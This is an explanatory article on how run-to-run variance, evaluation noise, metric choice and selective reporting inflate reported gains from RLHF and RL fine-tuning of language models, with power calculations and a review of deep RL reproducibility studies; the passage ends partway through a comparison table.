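# Seed variance, selective reporting and reproducibility of reported gains from RLHF and RL fine-tuning

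## What a reported gain is and where the numbers come from

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model. A model that already produces fluent text writes answers to prompts, a reward function scores the answers, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers who propose a new RL method usually support it with a reported gain, which is the trained model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) minus the score of a baseline. The baseline may be the same model before RL or a model trained by a rival method. Often the gain is based on one training run and a few small benchmarks, and it may not hold for a second training run, another test or a stronger baseline.

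### Two ways of computing a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Given a prompt and an answer, the reward model returns a number that predicts human preference. Finally, the researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the SFT model to score highly on the reward model. PPO learns to predict the expected reward, called a value estimate, and reinforces answers that score above it, while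 a penalty keeps the model from drifting far from its SFT starting point. The reward model's score is a proxy reward, meaning an estimate of the quality people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) attributes RLHF's tendency to over-optimise to the gap between this estimate and the quality itself.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) puts an automatic check in place of the reward model. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, with no SFT stage beforehand. For each question the model sampled 16 answers, and a program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the submitted code against test cases. The company avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them in large-scale training. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO),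 has no value estimate. It compares the answers to one question with each other and gives each an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a problem has the answer 12 and the model samples four answers. Each earns one point for the right number and one for putting its reasoning inside the required tags, since DeepSeek-AI weights accuracy and format equally. The first answer does both and gets 2. The second has the right number but no tags and gets 1, the third has the tags but the wrong number and also gets 1, and the fourth has neither and gets 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first answer more likely and the fourth less likely. The second and third answers earn the same reward even though only the second is correct, so a rule-based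 reward is a proxy too. The update also depends on which four answers the model sampled.

### From a checkpoint to "+5 points on AIME 2024"

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a high-school competition in which every answer is a number, and the 2024 set has 30 problems. To claim a five-point gain on it, researchers choose a checkpoint (the weights saved at some point in training) and a baseline to compare it with. An evaluation harness, the software that runs the test, puts each problem in a prompt, has the model generate one or more answers up to a maximum length, extracts the final number and checks it against the answer key. The score is the percentage correct, and the gain is the checkpoint's score minus the baseline's.

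Laboratories make these choices differently. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists how developers tested their released reasoning models on AIME 2024. DeepScaleR's developers sampled 16 answers per problem with the verl harness, and Open-RS's developers sampled 32 with lighteval. Oat-Zero's developers used their own code and sampled one answer per problem, with a limit of 3,000 tokens (word fragments), where most others allowed 32,768. They also set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero, so the model always took the most probable next token (greedy decoding).

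With one answer per problem, scores on 30 problems move in steps of 3.3 points, so two scores cannot differ by exactly five points. They can if each score is averaged over 64 answers per problem. That makes 1,920 answers, and a five-point gain means 96 more correct ones. But the answers still cover only 30 problems, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against computing the standard error as if they were 1,920 independent observations.

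Papers often report pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, or avg@k, which estimates that chance by averaging over k sampled answers per problem. DeepSeek-AI sampled 64 answers per AIME problem at a temperature of 0.6, having found that greedy decoding of long answers led to more repetition and to large differences between checkpoints. Researchers often use "pass@1" for both a single-sample score and a 64-sample average, so readers can't tell from the label alone how steady the number is.

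Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate. They drew a larger number n, counted the c correct ones, and computed for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of k-answer subsets with no correct answer in them. With four answers, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 1/4)² gives 44%, and Chen and colleagues proved that it is biased.

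The choice of metric can affect a reported score more than training does. The code model Codex solved 28.8% of Chen and colleagues' problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reached 77.9% on AIME 2024 by average pass@1 and 86.7% by majority vote over its answers. Comparing its majority-vote score with a pass@1 baseline would therefore show a gain of almost nine points without any training.

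### Four sources of randomness

The training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. In RL, these include the order of the prompts and the answers the model samples during training. If researchers train a small add-on to the model, its initial values are also random. Run-to-run variance is the spread in final results when someone trains the same recipe again with a new seed. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) isolates this variance because the seed in its RL method changes only the prompt order and the sampled answers, and every test uses greedy decoding. Final scores from three seeds ranged from 68.4% to 83.2% on one benchmark, but on four others the standard deviation was only 1.7 to 3.1 points.

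The evaluation seed determines which answers a finished model samples during testing. Testing the same checkpoint with several evaluation seeds separates this effect from that of training. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), on adapting vision-language models, includes such a check. The standard deviation was at most 5% of the mean score across three evaluation seeds, compared with 12 to 43% across training seeds. That ratio may not hold in other settings. On a maths test with 30 problems and one sampled answer per problem, evaluation seeds alone can move a score by several points.

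The choice of benchmark problems is a less visible source of randomness. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a draw from a large unseen population of similar questions, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the resulting uncertainty data noise. Wang's example is a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to a given question, another 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because the number correct has a standard deviation of about five. Neither re-testing on the same questions nor retraining with new seeds reveals this noise. It can be ignored only if the goal is to measure performance on those particular questions.

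Finally, the same model can give different answers on different machines. Computers round the result of each addition, so the sum of three numbers can depend on the order in which they are added. The type of GPU (the processor that runs the model), the number of GPUs and the number of prompts in a batch all affect that order. In one example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model using greedy decoding gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model wrote "have", and the two chains of reasoning diverged from there. In the same paper, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of about nine points across 12 hardware configurations in the common 16-bit format BF16, and zero in the more precise 32-bit format.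 *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching between two 16-bit formats changed greedy outputs even on identical hardware. Training involves the same kind of arithmetic, so a fixed training seed does not guarantee the same checkpoint on another machine.

### What the "±" measures

A "±" after a score may show a standard deviation, which measures the spread of individual results; a standard error, which measures the uncertainty of their average; or a 95% confidence interval, which extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the average. Whichever it is, it reflects only the factors the researchers varied.

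| How researchers obtain the "±" | Training seed | Evaluation seed | Choice of problems | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation over repeated tests of one checkpoint | no | yes | no | only if the tests use several |
| Standard error over problems, one sampled answer each | no | yes | yes | no |
| Standard error over problems, many answers averaged | no | yes, but reduced | yes | no |
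| Standard deviation over training runs, greedy testing | yes | no | no | only if the runs use several |
| Standard deviation over training runs, sampled testing | yes, mixed with the next column | yes | no | only if the runs use several |

Ouyang and colleagues reported that labellers preferred their largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. The ± 3% is a 95% confidence interval. More comparisons would narrow it, but it does not measure how much the preference rate would vary if InstructGPT were retrained.

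Hochlehnert and colleagues report that a small DeepSeek model scored 28.7 ± 4.8 on AIME 2024, where 4.8 is the standard deviation over ten evaluation seeds. Lambert's table of evaluation noise from the development of the Olmo 3 models lists a standard deviation of 0.54 over repeated tests on the same benchmark. The models differ, but much of the gap arises because 0.54 is the spread of a score averaged over 32 answers per problem, while 4.8 is the spread of a single pass through the problems. A reader who treated the two figures as the same quantity would badly misjudge one of the tests.

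Some researchers state the limits of their reported figures. The appendix of *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) gives standard deviations over three or four training seeds, with a warning that they are neither confidence intervals nor significance tests. For one stage of the method, all the seeds start from the same earlier checkpoint, so the spread excludes any variation from the earlier stages. Under the NeurIPS checklist, printed in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should name the factors of variability behind their error bars and state whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

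### How a gain can come out too large

Even when researchers act in good faith, a reported gain can exceed the true gain because of run-to-run variance, unreported runs, favourable benchmarks or weak baselines.

Run-to-run variance is as likely to lower a single result as to raise it, but it inflates published gains because researchers are more likely to write up a lucky run than an unlucky one. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) acknowledges that the project had been comparing recipes' scores without checking its assumption that training the same recipe twice would give the same score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, accepts a single seed for a claim about training speed, where repeated batches within the run bound the error, but not for a two-point gain in accuracy.

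When a team reports only its best run, luck biases the result upward. Lambert describes teams building a final model by trying perhaps ten learning rates, running several seeds on the best settings and keeping the strongest result. This is sensible when the goal is a good model, since a lucky run may have produced weights that are actually better. But the best run is weak evidence about the method unless the reader knows how many runs there were and whether the baseline had as many. Picking the checkpoint that scores highest on the test set introduces the same bias within a single run.

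Researchers can also choose which benchmarks to report. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested RL-trained models, some improved on AIME 2024 but showed no significant gain on AIME 2025, so a paper that reported only the 2024 results would have looked better than one that reported both. In RLHF, the favourable benchmark has often been an automatic chat leaderboard. Lambert recalls papers in which a 7-billion-parameter model outscored GPT-4 on such a leaderboard, and he thinks no model of that size could have beaten GPT-4 across comprehensive benchmarks at the time.

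A weak baseline raises the reported gain even when the new model is unchanged. Researchers can weaken the baseline by using an unsuitable prompt, cutting its answers short, or choosing a weaker model for comparison. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests on the benchmark MATH-500, the RL-trained Oat-Zero-7B scored 79.4%. The model it was trained from, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 64.3%, and the developer's instruction-tuned version of that model scored 82.9%. Depending on the baseline, Oat-Zero-7B is therefore 15 points better or 3.5 points worse. On AIME 2024, it beat both models.

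Some gains are too large for noise to explain. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, averaged over samples, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, a gain of about 19 problems out of 30. The choice of benchmark could still inflate such a result, because the competition took place before the July 2024 cutoff of the base model's training data, and DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that its filter for test problems cannot catch paraphrases.

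### Reproduction and replication

One of three ways to check a published gain is to repeat the analysis by rescoring the original models' saved answers. This involves no new training runs or sampled answers, so it doesn't show how the result varies with either, but it can catch mistakes in answer extraction and arithmetic. It requires only that the researchers released their models' outputs.

Reproduction means running the same code again, either the evaluation code or the training code. Re-evaluating a released checkpoint uses a new evaluation seed and usually a different machine, but it still tests the same training run, which may have been lucky. Only rerunning the training code with a new seed shows whether the recipe regularly produces checkpoints that perform as well, and this takes far more compute.

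Replication means testing the same claim with a new setup, such as a different base model, different data, an independent implementation or a new benchmark. The term is also used loosely, as when Hochlehnert and colleagues describe their "replication" of the Open-RS results, in which they retested the released checkpoints under their own protocol. Success under a new setup is stronger evidence than success in a re-run, because a bug or an accident in the original setup is unlikely to recur. Failure is harder to interpret, because the original gain may have been noise, or it may have been real but limited to the original model and benchmark.

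## The statistics of few runs and chosen results

A reported gain could be noise if repeating the training and testing could change the score by a similar amount. Researchers can use statistical theory to estimate this variation from the number of training runs, problems and sampled answers. They can also use it to estimate how much picking the best of several results inflates the reported score.

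### Three parts of the variance

Suppose a team trains one recipe n times with different training seeds, tests each model on the same q problems, samples k answers per problem, and averages everything into one score. The variance of that score, which is the square of its standard error, is approximately

variance = T/n + P/q + A/(n × q × k)

T is the run-to-run variance in the models' true accuracy. P measures how much the chance of a correct answer differs between problems. A is the variance from sampling answers, averaged over problems. Miller derives the P and A terms for a single model, but has no term for the training seed because the model is taken as given. An appendix by Wang shows why the training seed needs separate treatment. The random sampling of answers acts on each problem independently, so good luck on one problem tends to cancel bad luck on another. A training seed changes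 the whole model and can move many problems in the same direction, so adding problems does not average it away. (The formula omits one further term, for seeds that make a model better at some problems and worse at others. That term shrinks with more runs or more problems.)

More answers per problem reduce only the A term. More problems reduce P and A, and more training runs reduce T and A.

On a 30-problem test such as AIME, a model with 30% accuracy that answers each problem once has a binomial standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or 8.4 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 14% to 46%. This error combines P and A, which add up to p(1 − p) for right-or-wrong answers, where p is the accuracy. The split between P and A depends on the model. If the model solved some problems every time and the others never, A would be zero and repeated sampling would not reduce the error. Wang found that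 a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution describes the spread of difficulty well on real benchmarks, and under that distribution P and A are equal.

The table below uses that equal split and an illustrative run-to-run standard deviation of 5 points. The three middle columns are in squared points, so they add up to the square of the standard error.

| Design | Training seed | Problems | Sampled answers | Standard error (points) |
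|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 30 problems, 1 answer each | 25 | 35 | 35 | 9.7 |
| 1 run, 30 problems, 64 answers each | 25 | 35 | 0.5 | 7.8 |
| 1 run, 120 problems, 1 answer each | 25 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| 4 runs, 30 problems, 1 answer each | 6.3 | 35 | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| 4 runs, 120 problems, 64 answers each | 6.3 | 8.8 | 0.03 | 3.9 |

Sampling 64 answers measures one model on 30 particular problems very precisely, but in this example it removes only a fifth of the uncertainty about the recipe. If the claim concerns only those 30 problems, the "Problems" column does not apply.

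Greedy decoding removes the A term, but Miller advises against changing the temperature for this purpose because the variance may move into P. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, and P triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single answer is 1/4 in both cases, but at temperature zero, averaging repeated answers to the same question no longer reduces it.

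Researchers often estimate the A term by repeating the whole test a few times and taking the standard deviation of the totals. Wang shows that computing the variance for each problem and then averaging works much better. In a simulation with 100 problems and five repeats, this made the variance of the estimate about 500 times smaller. Estimating T, however, requires more training runs.

### How many runs a gain needs

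Suppose a team compares two recipes and trains each n times. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ, each average has variance σ²/n, and the difference between the averages has variance 2σ²/n. A two-sided test at the 5% level calls the difference significant if it exceeds z₁ = 1.96 standard errors. For the observed difference to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true gain Δ must lie another z₂ = 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

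Δ = (z₁ + z₂) × σ × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per recipe:

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

The 80% is the statistical power, the probability of detecting a true difference of size Δ. Rounded up, the formula gives these numbers of runs per recipe:

| True gain | σ = 1 point | σ = 2 points | σ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 points | 2 | 7 | 44 |
| 2 points | 4 | 16 | 99 |
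| 1 point | 16 | 63 | 393 |

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the figures of 16, 44 and 99 and puts σ at about 5 points in the book's own experiments. The number of runs needed quadruples if the gain is halved or σ is doubled. Detecting a two-point gain takes 198 training runs in total if σ is 5, and eight if σ is 1. So it makes little sense to call three seeds "enough" or "too few" without an estimate of σ, and measured values differ widely between recipes and benchmarks.

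The smallest entries in the table are too low, because the formula treats σ as known. A t-test, which estimates σ from the same runs, needs six runs rather than four to detect a two-point gain at σ = 1. One run per recipe gives no estimate of σ.

The σ in the formula is the spread between independent training runs. Verma warns against substituting the variation between checkpoints of one run or the uncertainty from a finite test set, since neither measures that spread. The measured spread also includes some noise from sampling answers. In the 30-problem example, that noise alone has a standard deviation of 5.9 points with one answer per problem and 0.7 points with 64. A team can therefore reduce σ by sampling more answers per problem, which usually takes much less compute than training more models.

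The number of runs needed also depends on the baseline. The model before RL is one fixed checkpoint with no run-to-run variance, so using it as the baseline removes the factor of 2 from the formula. At σ = 5, detecting gains of 5, 3 and 2 points then takes 8, 22 and 50 RL runs, respectively. Showing that one RL algorithm beats another still requires the full number of runs for each.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* applies the formula to supervised fine-tuning, with a σ of 4.4 points and a stricter power of 90%. Detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, required about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points required about 40, both more than the team could run.

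Comparing methods by single runs is unreliable. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) simulated researchers who run each method once and declare a winner if the gap exceeds about two standard deviations, a margin that matched typical published improvements. These researchers declared a winner in about 10% of cases where the methods were equal and missed about 75% of the improvements that the simulation counted as meaningful. The variances came from five supervised-learning tasks, so the exact rates may not carry over to RL.

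### What three training seeds can show

Researchers usually have to estimate σ from a few runs. With three runs, the 95% interval for the true σ extends from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the sample standard deviation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports this interval as 2.3 to 27.7 points for its own estimate of 4.4. If three runs gave a sample standard deviation of 5 points, the number of runs needed to detect a three-point gain could be from 12 to about 1,700. Ten runs narrow the interval to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the sample standard deviation.

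With two runs, the interval is even wider, from 0.45 to 32 times the sample value. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) adds the variance between two control seeds to intervals that otherwise reflect only the choice of problems, and estimates a minimum detectable effect near 0.03. This is better than ignoring the training seed, but with only two seeds, the 0.03 is a rough figure.

Small samples also tend to underestimate σ. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) works through a case in which a five-run pilot study underestimates σ by 40%, which is unlucky but not extraordinary. Researchers who relied on that estimate to plan a one-sided test for a gain of 0.9σ would choose 7 runs per algorithm when they need 17. The paper recommends at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula prescribes. For language models, following this advice will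 often cost more than the experiment itself.

Three seeds per recipe can establish a large gain. With so few runs, the t-test threshold is 2.78 standard errors rather than the large-sample 1.96, so the difference between the averages must exceed about 2.3 sample standard deviations. That is about 2.3 points if the standard deviation across runs is 1 point, and over 11 points if it is 5. Failing to reach the threshold is weak evidence that two recipes are equal, because with a standard deviation of 5 points, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain only if the gain is about 15 points or more.

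### Choosing the best result

A team that trains one recipe N times and reports only the highest score will usually overstate the recipe's average score. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chance that all N runs fall below a value x is Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single run does. The expected highest score is then 0.85σ above the average for three runs, 1.16σ for five, 1.54σ for ten and 1.87σ for twenty. Reporting the best of ten runs therefore adds 7.7 points on average if σ is 5, and 1.5 points if σ is 1. The excess grows slowly after the first few runs, so even a small search can produce a sizeable false gain.

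Suppose two methods are equally good, but the new method gets five runs, the baseline gets one, and the best run of each is reported. Each of the six runs is equally likely to be the best, so the new method wins five times out of six. Giving both methods the same number of runs and reporting the best of each removes this bias only if their standard deviations are the same. If the new method has a standard deviation of 5 points and the baseline has one of 1 point, reporting the best of ten runs favours the new method by about 6 points even when their averages are equal.

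Choosing the best checkpoint of a single run inflates the score in the same way, but less, because the checkpoints resemble each other. If any two scores have correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), since whatever the checkpoints share raises or lowers all their scores together. A correlation of 0.75 halves the excess. Test noise is mostly not shared, because each checkpoint gets freshly sampled answers. If twenty equally good checkpoints are each tested once on the 30 problems of the earlier example, the top scorer will appear about 11 points better than it is, or 1.4 points better if the team samples 64 answers per problem. Verma describes a search agent's checkpoint that scored 66.7% on roughly 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500. A team can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of problems and reporting its score on another.

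The same numbers apply to choosing among benchmarks. If a method has no effect and its measured gains on five independent benchmarks each have a standard error of 4 points, the largest gain will average 4.7 points. Significance tests do not prevent this. At the 5% level, the chance that at least one of five independent tests gives a false positive is 23%, and with ten tests it is 40%. A common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the test on each of five benchmarks would use a 1% level.

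Benchmark scores from the same checkpoint are rarely independent. A lucky training run can raise all of them, so gains on five benchmarks from one run are not five separate confirmations of the recipe. Selection effects also combine, since five seeds with four checkpoints each, tested on three benchmarks, give 60 scores to choose from. If these scores were independent and equally noisy, the largest would lie about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. Because they are correlated, the real excess is smaller.

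### Significant results from small studies

Even a team that reports every run can exaggerate a gain if it publishes only when the result is significant. Suppose a new method is truly 2 points better, σ is 5, and the team trains each method three times. The standard error of the difference is 5 × √(2/3), or 4.1 points, so the observed gain must exceed 8 points to be significant. Every significant gain is then at least four times the true gain. The table shows how the exaggeration changes with more runs, treating σ as known.

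| Runs per method | Smallest significant gain | Chance of a significant gain | Average significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 points | 7% | 9.8 points |
| 16 | 3.5 points | 20% | 4.5 points |
| 44 | 2.1 points | 47% | 2.9 points |
| 99 | 1.4 points | 80% | 2.2 points |

With three runs per method, the average significant gain is almost five times the true gain. The new method also has a 0.7% chance of coming out significantly worse, so about one in eleven significant results has the wrong sign. A small study can reach significance only with a large estimate, though readers often take significance as a sign that the study overcame its noise.

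If a second team repeats the three-run experiment exactly, it has a 7% chance of finding a significant gain, even though the gain is real. A team that plans its sample size from the published 9.8 points will also choose far too few runs. The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results, and estimates are right on average without that selection. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of an RL algorithm on a simulated running task. With five runs each, they found a difference of 1,382 reward units, which was not significant in a t-test. They then used ten runs each, and the difference was 1,633 and clearly significant.

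### Paired comparisons

When two models take the same test, comparing them problem by problem can remove much of the noise. The variance of the difference between scores A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive if the two models tend to fail on the same problems, which is likely when both come from the same base model. An unpaired analysis ignores this covariance, so it overstates the noise.

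This example again uses two models that are each about 30% accurate on 30 problems, and assumes that their chances of solving a problem have a correlation of 0.9 across problems. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy, in percentage points, is as follows.

| | 1 answer per problem | 64 answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Paired | 8.8 | 2.8 |

Pairing removes the variation in question difficulty that both models face, and averaging over several answers to each question removes the randomness of individual answers. Neither helps much alone. Wang gives similar figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison with one answer per question, by 8 points with either pairing or averaging, and by only 2 to 4 points with both.

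Wang also re-analysed two training curves on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks. Both runs started from the same checkpoint. An unpaired analysis did not distinguish them. A paired analysis gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, which rose to 3.5 when the results were also averaged over five consecutive checkpoints. This is strong evidence that one trained model was better than the other on such tasks, but much weaker evidence about which recipe is better, because each recipe had only one training run.

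Pairing by problem does not remove the variance due to the training seed. In the 30-problem example, the most careful design had a standard error of 2.8 points, and adding a seed standard deviation of 5 points for each recipe raises it to 7.6. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed, and they differed significantly more often than chance predicts on one benchmark and less often on another. A significant problem-by-problem test can therefore correctly detect a difference between two checkpoints that is due only to the seed.

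Researchers can also pair runs by training seed. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends training both methods with the same seed, recording the difference in their scores, and repeating this for several seeds. If scores under the same seed have correlation ρ, the required number of runs is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 the 44 runs per recipe become 22. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds that pairing helps in an economic simulation when outcomes under the same seed are positively correlated, and leaves open whether it helps in other kinds of training. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) cautions that the same seed may affect two methods very differently. That seems likely in RL fine-tuning. A shared seed can fix the order of the prompts, but once the two models' weights differ, they write different answers and learn from different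 data.

With very few seeds, pairing can make a comparison weaker. With three pairs, a paired t-test has two degrees of freedom instead of the four in an unpaired test, which raises the threshold from 2.78 to 4.30 standard errors. Pairing then helps only if the correlation between paired runs is above roughly 0.6.

The bootstrap does not solve the problem of having few runs. It builds an interval by repeatedly resampling the observed differences with replacement. *When +1% Is Not Enough* uses a version of it on the per-seed differences. If all three differences have the same sign, every resampled average has that sign too, so the interval excludes zero. For two equal methods this happens a quarter of the time, rather than the 5% expected of a 95% interval. A sign test needs at least six pairs, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% level. Colas and colleagues advise against bootstrap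 tests with fewer than 20 runs.

Pairing makes a small study informative when problem difficulty and sampled answers cause most of the noise. This happens, for example, when run-to-run variance is low or when the goal is only to find which of two finished models is better.

### When the assumptions fail

The formulas above assume that scores are roughly normal, runs are independent, and both methods have the same variance. The equal-variance assumption is the easiest to relax. The sum of the two variances replaces 2σ² in the power formula, and Welch's t-test, which Colas and colleagues recommend, does not require equal variances.

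Independence is harder to secure. Runs that share a starting checkpoint, a reward model or a set of tuned hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) also share whatever luck went into those choices. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of an average of n runs with correlation ρ as

σ²/n + ρσ²(n − 1)/n

As n grows, the first term vanishes but the second approaches ρσ². If σ is 5 and ρ is 0.3, the standard error never falls below 2.7 points, however many runs the team adds. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, varying only the initial weights never gave more precision than about two fully independent runs, each with its own hyperparameter search. Runs that start from the same SFT checkpoint and differ only in seed can support a claim about RL from that checkpoint, but they are weak evidence about RL from another.

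Problems can also depend on each other. Miller found that on DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, the standard error was three times larger after accounting for this grouping. The normal approximation is also doubtful for very small tests. Wang applies it to tests with more than about 100 problems, whereas AIME has 30.

Normality is a reasonable assumption for some kinds of training. Bouthillier and colleagues found that it described their supervised tasks well, but the RL scores of Colas and colleagues appeared to have two peaks. Colas and colleagues repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into two random groups and tested for a difference between them. Because both groups came from the same algorithm, any significant difference was a false positive. At the 5% level with five runs per group, a bootstrap test gave false positives about 10% of the time, and Welch's test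 slightly more than 5% of the time.

When some runs collapse, the distribution of scores can have two peaks. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 from three seeds, and interprets the spread more as an occasional failure than as symmetric noise. Suppose a recipe scores 76 in two-thirds of runs and 68 in the rest. Its average is 73.3, but 30% of three-run studies will contain no collapse. Those studies will report 76 with almost no spread, so the result will appear very precise in a t-test. If researchers compare this recipe with itself, using three runs on each side, there is a 42% chance that only one side will include a collapse, and that side's average will be at least 2.7 points lower.

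The selection figures change too. The best of five such runs is almost always 76, which is only 0.7σ above the average rather than 1.16σ. Rare collapses are hard to detect. If one run in ten fails, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

When some runs collapse, a mean and standard deviation describe the recipe badly, and the share of collapsed runs is worth reporting separately from the scores of the others. Some deep-RL researchers prefer averages that exclude extreme runs, such as the interquartile mean, but these can hide failures that matter to a user who can train only once. Dropping failed runs from the new method but not from the baseline is another way of choosing the best result.

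## Repeated-run experiments in deep reinforcement learning, 2017 to 2024

In deep RL, a neural network learns to play a video game or control a simulated robot by trial and error, usually from random initial weights. Many runs take only minutes or hours, so researchers could repeat them often enough to measure how much results varied. They did this years before RL fine-tuning of language models became common, and later criticism of language-model results draws on their work.

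### Identical runs that looked like different algorithms

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, trained two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Half-Cheetah, with two algorithms. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour, and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) learns partly from stored past experience. After tuning the settings with five runs each, they trained TRPO ten times on each robot, changing only the training seed. They split the ten runs at random into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. The two groups differed significantly on Half-Cheetah (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016) but not on Hopper (p = 0.18).

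*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) presents the same Half-Cheetah test, with identical t and p values. The two papers share several authors, and the two reports of the test should count as one result.

The test shows that a false difference can appear even when each average covers five runs, but it does not measure how often this happens. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and about six of those splits would be significant at the 5% level even with a perfectly calibrated test. The reported t is also an average over the whole training curve, where neighbouring points are far from independent. Estimating how often false differences occur requires many repeated splits, as in the experiment by Colas and colleagues.

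Colas and colleagues also show that identical code can produce a statistically significant difference. They ran the same DDPG code on Half-Cheetah under two labels, "Algo1" and "Algo2", with five runs each. Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 reward units.

Small studies also missed real differences. For the two DDPG variants whose difference became significant only with ten runs each, Colas and colleagues calculated a 51% chance of missing a gap of the observed size with five runs each, and a 19% chance with ten. The estimates of noise were also unstable enough to reverse which variant appeared noisier. The standard deviations of the two variants were 1,341 and 990 with five runs, and 1,086 and 1,454 with ten.

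Published work at the time rarely used more runs than this. Henderson and colleagues list the number of runs in seven papers. Four used three or five, and the paper that introduced PPO used between three and nine. The other two averaged only their best runs, five in one paper and two or three in the other. Colas and colleagues later described all the reviewed papers as using five seeds or fewer, which isn't quite right because the PPO paper used up to nine.

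### Settings, tasks and codebases

Settings often mattered more than the seed. In tests by Henderson and colleagues, PPO scored 2,201 ± 323 (standard error over five runs) on Half-Cheetah with two hidden layers of 64 units, and −1,180 ± 444 with layers of 400 and 300 units. Each update changed the agent's behaviour about 33 times as much with the larger network, which therefore probably needed a different learning rate. A researcher who changed the network without retuning would conclude that PPO fails on this task.

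Islam and colleagues found that the larger network worked best for TRPO, but two papers that used TRPO or DDPG as baselines had used smaller networks. An earlier benchmark paper reported an average return (total reward per episode) of 1,914 for TRPO on Half-Cheetah after 500 iterations. Islam and colleagues obtained 3,576 by tuning the settings in the same codebase. A new method scoring 3,000 would have beaten the published figure but not the tuned one. Two earlier papers recommended multiplying DDPG's rewards by 0.1, but Islam and colleagues got much higher returns on Half-Cheetah without rescaling the rewards.

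The choice of task could reverse a ranking of algorithms. Henderson and colleagues compared four algorithms, including ACKTR, a relative of TRPO, on four simulated robots. The table gives the average return over five runs, with 95% bootstrap intervals.

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
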